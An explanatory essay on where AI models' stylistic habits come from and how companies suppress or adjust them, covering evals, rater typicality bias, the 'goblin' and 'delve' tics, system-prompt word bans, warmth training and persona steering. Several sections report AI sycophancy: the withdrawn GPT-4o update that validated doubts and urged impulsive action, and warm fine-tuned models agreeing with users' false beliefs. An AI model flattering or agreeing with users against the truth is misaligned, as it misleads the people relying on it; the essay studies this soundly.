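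Developers now often use a model to judge responses, as with some of the preference data for Olmo 3. This shifts influence from the contractors to the judge model and the person who writes its instructions. When Anthropic uses its constitution to rank responses, the people who wrote the document take on part of a rater's job.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short prompts that OpenAI uses to test whether its models follow the Model Spec. The prompts cover 225 clauses of the Spec, including ones about personality and tone. Models helped write the prompts, and at least one researcher reviewed each. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short note on what compliance means in that case. An answer passes if its median score is 6 or 7.

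| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models do better overall, but the percentages are rough. Guo and Wolfe warn that there are few prompts for such a broad document, that most show simple everyday situations, and that the scores give no extra weight to important or common cases. Older models are also judged by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. The model that served as the grader got the highest score, and it might favour answers resembling its own.

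Outside researchers have run a similar check across the industry. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements of intended behaviour. It also used the developers' own models as judges, reasoning that a model should at least follow its developer's rules as judged by that developer's own model. Even so, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Neither overall figure measures style separately, so a model could score well while missing the intended tone, or score badly for unrelated reasons. Now that OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style rules, future tests of its models will have fewer published statements about tone to check.

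### What businesses and users can change

Businesses that build on a model have wide freedom over its voice. In one of OpenAI's test prompts, a business has set up "HaikuBot", which must answer everything with a single haiku. When a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from, the model must still write only one, because the business's instructions outrank the user's request, even though that request is reasonable. OpenAI gives businesses this latitude because it trusts that those with overly restrictive rules will lose customers to competitors.

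Someone who dislikes a shopping app's cheerful assistant can shop elsewhere, but an employee may have to use whatever assistant their employer has bought. Users may also not know that a developer message exists, so they may blame the model for a tone that a business requested.

OpenAI promised in 2025 that personalization in its own consumer products would never override anything ranked above a guideline. Most of the style rules were guidelines, so users could change nearly all of them by asking or, in some products, by choosing a personality setting. Each choice affects only the person who makes it, and users who want to change the default for everyone have to persuade the company.

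### Protest and public consultation

Users persuaded OpenAI to change its plans in August 2025. The company launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o, its previous main model, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that the replacement seemed cold, and some said the change felt like losing a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned the following week. OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer by adding small touches such as "Good question".

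The protest shows that a default voice can matter to people as much as a model's abilities do. It also shows that some users have more influence than others, since those most attached to GPT-4o complained, while those who preferred a cooler tone had less reason to speak up. Months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of the same model for being too flattering. When the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though by then only paying users could.

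Consultation can reach people who wouldn't protest. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants could propose principles and vote on one another's through Polis, an online platform that identifies points of agreement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

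Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a "public constitution" that overlapped with its own by roughly half but put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The company trained a small model on each version and found the two models about equally capable, though the one trained on the public version showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic didn't adopt the public version as a whole, but it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

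In an August 2025 OpenAI survey, more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked alternative answers to prompts on contested subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those a model produced by applying the company's Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed, and OpenAI revised the Spec in some places where they did not.

Both consultations gave people a say mainly over values and conduct. Participants did not choose between a warm and a dry default, or decide whether a model should keep their regional grammar. A panel could answer such questions, since it can rank three boiler messages as easily as three answers about politics. But the sponsoring company would still choose the questions, recruit the panel and decide what to do with the results. So far, the clearest case of outsiders changing a default voice came about through a wave of complaints.

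### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the public Spec may omit details, and says the document doesn't cover every internal policy or every part of how it trains its models. Outsiders generally can't read the current instructions to raters, find out who the raters are, or learn how much a pleasing tone raises an answer's score. They also can't see the rejected versions of a model, which would show what alternatives the company had.

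Researchers can count a model's contractions or identify it from its word choice, but it is hard to tell who is responsible for a particular habit, because the same habit could come from a written rule, a rater's taste or another model's examples. Olmo 3's developers released its training data and intermediate versions, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure the effect of each training stage. Nobody outside OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can do the same for the models that most people write with.

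## How training turns a stylistic preference into a habit

Some of a model's stylistic habits are intended, and others are side effects of something else the company wanted. When OpenAI asked for playful language, for example, its model also picked up a habit of mentioning goblins. Both kinds can arise in the same way, because training makes a model more likely to write whatever scores slightly better than the alternatives.

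### From a near coin toss to a habit

Suppose a model opens 10% of its answers with "Great question", and raters comparing two otherwise equal answers pick the one with the phrase 52 times out of 100. Four steps can turn this slight preference into a strong habit.

1. The developer collects the ratings. A rater who barely cares still has to pick one answer, so the lean ends up in the data.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the preferred ones score higher. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Odds of 52 to 48 give a gap of 0.08.
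3. The developer trains the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the probabilities it started with. A number called *β* sets the weight of the penalty.
4. At the best trade-off between score and penalty, training has multiplied the odds of the phrase by exp(gap/*β*).

If *β* is 0.1, the share of answers that open with "Great question" rises from 10% to 20%. At 0.05 it rises to 36%, and at 0.02 to 86%. The developer chooses *β*, and the raters' taste is the same in all three cases. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because real training may stop before it reaches this optimum and reward models make mistakes.

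### Why familiar phrasing has an advantage

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have one lean that affects almost every subject, which is a preference for familiar text. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting lean typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model gives it, since a base model has learned from a vast body of text. The reward then has two main parts:

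reward = true quality + *α* × log(base probability)

The weight *α* is how much raters favour typical answers. (The full formula also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt and later cancels out.) With the penalty from step 3, the best strategy gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/*β*). The typicality term then becomes a power, because exp(*α* × log *p* / *β*) is the same as *p*^(*α*/*β*). The result, where ∝ means "is proportional to", is:

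trained probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + *α*/*β*) × exp(true quality/*β*)

Whenever *α* is above zero, the exponent is above one, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them, so the model favors the more typical ones. Zhang and colleagues think such ties in quality are common in creative writing.

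The tenant's message to the landlord could open equally well with "I hope you're well", which has a base probability of 0.6, or "Sorry to bother you", which has 0.4. Cubing these probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing each result by their sum gives 0.77 and 0.23.

| Exponent | *α*/*β* | "I hope you're well" | "Sorry to bother you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
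| 5 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

To test whether *α* is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public set of answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the answer that was more probable under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, with a fitted *α* of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. In four more sets of preference data, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

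Some of the measured bias could be a preference for quality, since equally correct answers can differ in other ways, such as clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable. The size of the exponent is even less certain. Zhang and colleagues fitted *α* to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total, so *β* would have to be about 0.003 to give an exponent of 3. The ratings support the direction of the effect much better than they support exponents as large as those in the table.

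Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias, because a large sample averages out random differences between raters but not a taste that most of them share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a reward model that captured raters' preferences perfectly could preserve the bias.

Asking differently can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this method made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Models asked to name one US state at a time kept choosing ones like California and Texas. When asked for a whole distribution, one model gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Karouzos and colleagues concluded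 that changes made when the model is writing can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning, which didn't restore variety. The habit may therefore weaken when the request is unusual, but a tenant who needs one message is unlikely to ask for five with probabilities.

### Narrowing before anyone compares answers

Typicality bias among raters can't explain all the narrowing, because some of it happens before the preference stage. Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning and only another 4% in the preference stage. Its developers then made the Instruct version by training Think further on examples from more sources, and it regained a median of 40% of the lost variety.

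Other research found the reverse order. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and the preference stage reduced it. After that stage, for 40% to 79% of the questions on one test, all the answers to a given question meant much the same. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model less or more varied than the text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the data. Karouzos and colleagues probably give the best available explanation, which is that broader examples leave more variety for the preference stage to remove.

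### The goblins

The typicality formula can explain how a phrase that is already more likely than its alternatives becomes even more likely, but not how an unusual word like "goblin" becomes a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces that habit through several models. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming at the time.

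The increase in goblin mentions was bigger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced most of them to a ChatGPT personality setting called Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In the setting's system prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful, wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI published don't mention creatures.

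OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward signal that staff had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the answers with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

The company applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Both kinds of answer come from the same parameters, so training that makes a word likelier in one setting can make it likelier elsewhere. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop:

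1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of them contain a creature.
2. The model uses creatures more often in the answers it writes during later training.
3. Staff reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model learns the words again by imitation and uses them even more readily.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

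OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained them. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without that setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). Users soon found the instruction and shared it. OpenAI also published a command that removes it.

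OpenAI's evidence that the reward favoured mentions of creatures is strong, because it compared answers to the same tasks. Its evidence that the reward caused the habit to spread beyond the Nerdy prompt is more circumstantial. The company did not report training a second model without the reward, so something else could have made those mentions more common both with and without the prompt. GPT-5.5 showed the habit without the Nerdy setting, but either the fine-tuning examples or the reward could have sustained it.

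### Accidents without a reward, and rewards without a habit

OpenAI could tell that the goblins were an accident because it knew what it had asked for. Outsiders can sometimes trace a habit too, if the developer publishes its training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that Tülu 3, an open model, tended to add unrequested computer code when a question used formal vocabulary, because such vocabulary was concentrated in its coding examples. Of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the training data, 85% were in a single coding dataset. Nobody had to prefer code in answers to formal questions, because formal wording and code occurred together in the examples.

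Rewarding a feature doesn't always make it a habit. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) looked at the phrase "rather than", which some readers find overused in recent research papers. Openly available reward models scored sentences higher with their "rather than" clauses than with different clauses of the same length. But Tülu 3 rarely used the construction after any stage of training, and its final version used it no more than the version after supervised fine-tuning did. The test was small, with one sample per stage. Commercial models use the phrase much more, and it is hard to say why without their training data. A reward model's scores are therefore only a clue to the source of a habit. OpenAI had better evidence about the source of the goblins because it could watch the words become more common during training.

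### Where "delve" came from

The most studied accidental habit is ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason. ChatGPT-3.5 also used them more than human scientists did. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and earlier abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not just reproducing its training text.

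Their next test pointed to the later stages of training. They gave human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model. Both kinds were about equally predictable to the base version, but ChatGPT's were more predictable to the chat version, which Meta had trained further with examples and human feedback.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested the role of human feedback more directly. They first had the base and fully trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue the same 9,853 abstracts. From the base version to the trained one, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and all but one of them more often than the human authors did. But the two versions also differ in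 their fine-tuning examples, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

In the second part, an experiment on raters, Juzek and Ward had the trained model write many versions of 50 abstracts. They selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had far more of the words that training had boosted. They recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, because companies often hire raters there. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the boosted words 52.4% of the time.

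A preference of that size, about the same as in the "Great question" example, could create a habit, but the result is fragile. The main significance test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between raters and between texts. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the lead over an even split is only about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten.

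Juzek and Ward also excluded from the experiment every version that contained "delve" or another of the best-known AI words, because readers had begun to react against them. In their 2024 experiment, participants seemed wary of abstracts that began with "delve". Something similar may have happened with "nuanced" in 2025. Participants chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. People who now associate a word with AI may dislike it even if raters in 2022 found it impressive, and no new experiment can recreate what those raters thought.

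A popular explanation for the raters' taste is their regional English. The journalist Alex Hern suggested in 2024 that "delve" might be more common in the English of the people who rated answers, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which samples many national varieties, and found no variety in which they were especially common. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because most of the samples have only about a million words, which is small for measuring a rare word. The 2025 experiment can't settle whether regional English is the cause either, because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States.

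The raters' age is another possible explanation. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT. The task itself might also be responsible, because someone skimming two abstracts on an unfamiliar subject may treat scholarly words as a sign of quality. In that case, raters in London would have pushed the model in the same direction as raters in Lagos. Juzek and Ward don't choose between these explanations.

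### Why different companies' models sound alike

Different models share many accidental habits, which is unexpected if those habits depend on each company's own raters and rewards. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing and listed the 120 words that each model overused most. "Flickered" was on the list for 66 models. Forty-six models also overused phrases like "voice barely a whisper".

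In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported on 25 of them in detail. They used a program to represent the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the answers were, with identical answers scoring 1. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Sometimes even the wording matched. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

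A similarity score of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the score for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request and found a typical score of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale.

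Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Fifteen newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compared time to a river in 80.5% of their answers. In the original study, 43 open models did so in 90.2% of theirs. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example makes models look more alike than they usually are. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also choose a river most of the time.

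Models that share an idea can still be easy to tell apart by their wording. A user who switches from one company's assistant to another may therefore notice a new writing style but get much the same suggestion.

Jiang and colleagues don't settle why models converge. Developers may train on overlapping data or on text that other models wrote. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for the cause of one case of this convergence. They asked four small models for 5,000 stories each. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Just over half mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. That name appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of novels from 2007 to 2021.

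Elias is rare in Olmo 3's training data too. Of the nearly 79,000 stories in the later stages of its training, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. Their share rose from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in the preference stage and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. A general preference for familiar text can't easily explain this, because a lighthouse keeper called Elias isn't typical of fiction or of the model's training stories.

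Hamilton and Mimno think that all current models have probably learned from the same preference data, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish theirs. They also noticed that many of the other stories in Olmo 3's training data involved copyrighted characters or adult content. Training may teach models to avoid both, which would leave gentle stories about clockmakers and lighthouse keepers as the safest to tell, but they haven't tested this idea. If it is right, the companies' restrictions on what their models write about have unintentionally narrowed how the models tell stories as well.

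## What suppressing or permitting a trait does to a model's character

A company that dislikes one of its model's habits can forbid the habit, train it away, or alter the model's internal activity as it writes. Users mostly complain about how the text sounds, but changing a model's tone may also change how it treats people, because the same training can shape both its tone and its willingness to tell someone they are wrong.

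### Five tools

| Tool | Where it works | How to undo it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the system prompt | Only in products that use that prompt | Delete the instruction | The model follows it too literally, or only in part |
| Filtering the training data | In every product built on the next model | Train again with the data restored | Good uses of the feature disappear too |
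| Changing the reward signal | In every product built on the model | Go back to an earlier version, or train again | The model learns conduct that nobody intended |
| Training on a written character | In every product built on the model | Go back to an earlier version | Many traits move together |
| Steering internal activations | Wherever someone can alter the model as it runs | Stop steering | The text becomes incoherent, or other behaviour changes |

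Companies often combine them, as OpenAI did when it used a prompt instruction, data filtering and a changed reward against the goblins.

### The flattery rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had adjusted the default personality to make it "more intuitive and effective". It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model's sycophancy, as researchers call this behaviour, also included validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

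OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted by Willison (2025) in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Such feedback rewards both praise and agreement, because either can please someone in the moment. The episode therefore shows that a change meant for the personality can alter conduct, but not that the flattering tone caused the bad advice. OpenAI could roll back the update quickly because it still had the earlier version, but doing so also meant losing whatever the update had improved.

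Anthropic added a rule against flattery to Claude Sonnet 4's system prompt, telling the model never to begin by calling a question or idea good, great, fascinating or "any other positive adjective". Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, thinks that GPT-4o's troubles prompted the rule, and that they came too late for Anthropic to fix the problem in training. He calls such rules hot fixes and argues that companies later train the next model to behave the same way without them. The rule covers only how an answer begins, so a model could obey it and still agree with everything the user says.

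### Bans on words and punctuation

Anthropic publishes the English text of its prompts on documentation pages in several languages, so outsiders can follow one hot fix over time. The dates below come from Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) and two of Anthropic's pages, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Rule on wording |
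|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | No ban on these words |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | The ban is back, now with a reason |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | The same ban and reason |
| 30 October | Claude Opus 5 | The ban stays, and Anthropic adds a list of mannerisms to avoid |

The October list covers asides between em dashes, "not X, but Y" framing, sentences that use a colon to set up a reveal, scare quotes around invented labels, and stock phrases such as "worth noting". Anthropic kept the list in the November version.

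When the word ban disappeared in April, Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. Three months later a newer model needed the rule again. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) guesses that Fable 5.1 had the rule either because the habit was hard to train out or because staff noticed it too late. Anthropic had by then used the ban for three models, so the first explanation is more likely.

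Anthropic says it bans words like "honestly" because Claude is honest by default and can make its point without modifiers that "come off as disingenuous". But removing "honestly" from a sentence doesn't change whether the sentence is true, so the ban can improve only how honest the model seems.

These rules apply in Claude's apps but not to businesses that connect to the model directly through its programming interface (the API), according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The company publishes only one version of each current prompt, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

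A prompt can also influence style through its own wording. In Fable 5.1's prompt, Anthropic bans "genuinely" but later asks Claude to acknowledge people's bad experiences "proportionately and genuinely". It also bans asides between em dashes, though the prompt contains some. These inconsistencies may matter because models copy from their prompts. The prompt includes an example in which a user asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog, and Claude declines and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison tried that request for *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), he got the axolotl, in almost the same words. An Anthropic staff member quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* said that examples tend to constrain the newest models, because the models are more imaginative than the examples.

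OpenAI handled em dashes differently: it left the default alone and made the model follow users' requests to avoid them. ChatGPT used to keep using the dashes even when a user asked it to stop, as Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports. In November 2025, Sam Altman announced that it would now comply if users put the request in their custom instructions, a setting that applies to all their chats. He called this a "small-but-happy win". Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* (2025) reports that asking in an ordinary message might still not work, so the change may have helped only people who knew about the setting.

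### Training models to be warmer

The best test of whether a company can change tone without changing conduct is an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite every answer in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of 8 billion to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten answers.

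The original and warm versions answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors on all four tasks, from 4.9 percentage points more on general knowledge to 8.6 more on medicine. The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the same questions.

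| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat. Ibrahim and colleagues' abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points. That range is well above most of these averages, so it probably describes the conditions and models with the largest effects.

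The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and nearly all of them did as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. Warm answers were shorter, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. In the most informative control, the researchers rewrote the same answers in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and fine-tuned three of the models on them. Error rates for these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), used only two models for this control, and adding GPT-4o did not change the conclusion.

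Fine-tuning on a new style therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate tone, because Ibrahim and colleagues defined a warm style to include "validating language" as well as empathy, informality and words like "we". A model that learns to validate people may well validate their mistakes too. A friendly style without the validation might reduce accuracy less, but the study can't show how much less. The researchers also checked only 50 of the rewritten answers for changes in meaning, so they may have missed some loss of content.

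Asking for warmth in a system prompt, with no training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in another. A business that writes "be warm and supportive" in its prompt may therefore get more agreement than it wants.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model trained on their conversations may learn to do the same when it is warm, and raters may prefer a warm answer to a correct one. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but leave open whether this would work. All five models date from 2024, and the companies that make today's assistants may train for warmth more carefully.

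### Training on a written character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the training companies use to give a model a character. They applied it to three small models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, using 11 characters, including humorous, poetic, loving and malicious ones.

1. The researchers write about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
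2. A larger model answers prompts while playing that character. The small model answers the same prompts in its usual way, and training pushes it towards the larger model's answers and away from its own.
3. The small model then writes about its own character 10,000 times and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers train it further on these texts, which add details that the ten statements leave out.

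All the characters declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own way. The original model said it couldn't help, and the sarcastic one joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the method changes manner more than content. They also report that a trained character withstands attempts to break it better than one set by a prompt or by steering, and that scores on common ability tests hardly change. The stable scores are only mildly reassuring, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did well on standard tests while agreeing with sad users who were wrong.

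The method does change many traits at once. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly gave a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. Another model judged which trait the answer showed. They used 25,000 such choices to rank the traits by how strongly the model favoured them. Training towards a character raised the traits it called for and lowered opposing ones that the ten statements may never have mentioned. Training also made the model's preferences between traits much stronger.

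Two of the characters are relevant to the warmth problem: a loving one that validates people's feelings, and a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths out of concern for humanity. Both made the small Llama model less arrogant, but the flourishing one also made it less sycophantic. A model can apparently be both kind and candid if someone writes both traits into its character, although this test measured which traits the model preferred, not whether its answers were correct.

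The most important result for linguistic diversity is that models from three companies became much more alike because they had learned from the same short description. The average correlation between their trait rankings, where 1 means identical order, rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same characters. Part of the increase may come from the method, since the same model judged the traits and supplied the example answers. Still, companies that write similar descriptions of an ideal assistant could end up with similar assistants even if they never share any data.

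### Steering a model from the inside

Steering changes a trait without any retraining. As a model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced an automatic way to find the direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method: collect activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, and subtract one average from the other. The result, *v*, is the persona vector. To steer, the developer adds a multiple of it to the activations *h*:

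new *h* = *h* + *α* × *v*

A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. In a made-up example where the model's state is only two numbers, flattering answers average (5, 2) and plain ones average (1, 2), so the flattery vector is the difference, (4, 0). If the model's state is (4, 3), an *α* of −0.5 moves it to (2, 3). If the humour vector is (3, 3), it points partly in the same direction as the flattery vector, so suppressing flattery also makes the model less funny.

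Researchers disagree about how much this overlap matters. *PERSONA* (2026) found that trait vectors overlap but that the side effects are predictable. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that a trait strengthens steadily as *α* rises, as it would with a slider, but it excluded settings that made the text more than 50% less predictable to a model, a sign of lost fluency. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) rejects the slider comparison. It found that two traits that were each easy to steer could interfere with each other when combined, while traits the model already showed by default held steady. These findings are compatible if steering is reliable for one trait at a moderate strength and less reliable for combinations.

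*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested what else changes when a trait is suppressed. Fine-tuning models on data full of an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy or making things up, raised the share of answers showing the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering, a technique from *Persona Vectors*, adds the trait's vector during this training so that the model has to learn less of the trait itself. It kept the text coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. Steering the original models away from the trait as they wrote brought it below 6%, but coherence fell to 40% in one case, a Llama model steered away from making things up. Because the original models had little of the trait to begin with, these results don't show that steering could suppress it in a model that had learned it thoroughly.

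Steering also affected how the models handled harmful requests, mostly for the better, but not in a Llama model steered on sycophancy. Each result comes from a single run. More precise steering may do less damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) controlled a humorous persona with the least loss of coherence by steering only a few of the model's components.

### Removed or replaced

Banning "honestly" or bullet points might only remove clutter and leave the model's character unchanged. Alternatively, the model might replace one recognisable style with another, and its range of expression might narrow as more rules are added.

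Breunig's complaint about two Claude models supports the idea that suppressing one trait can produce another in its place. He writes, from impression rather than counts, that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing short, curt points into dense paragraphs. He partly blames a prompt that told Fable 5, without giving a reason, to keep bullets out of reports and explanations. Anthropic relaxed the rule for Fable 5.1. But Breunig found the same habit in Opus 5, whose official prompt already allowed bullets on 24 July if they made the text clearer. Unless an unpublished version of that prompt was stricter, the habit in Opus 5 must have come from training.

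In July Anthropic banned "honestly", and its October additions to the Opus 5 prompt also banned the stock phrase "honest caveat". The model may have kept the habit of announcing its honesty and changed the wording. It may equally have used both phrases all along, and the second only became annoying once the first was gone.

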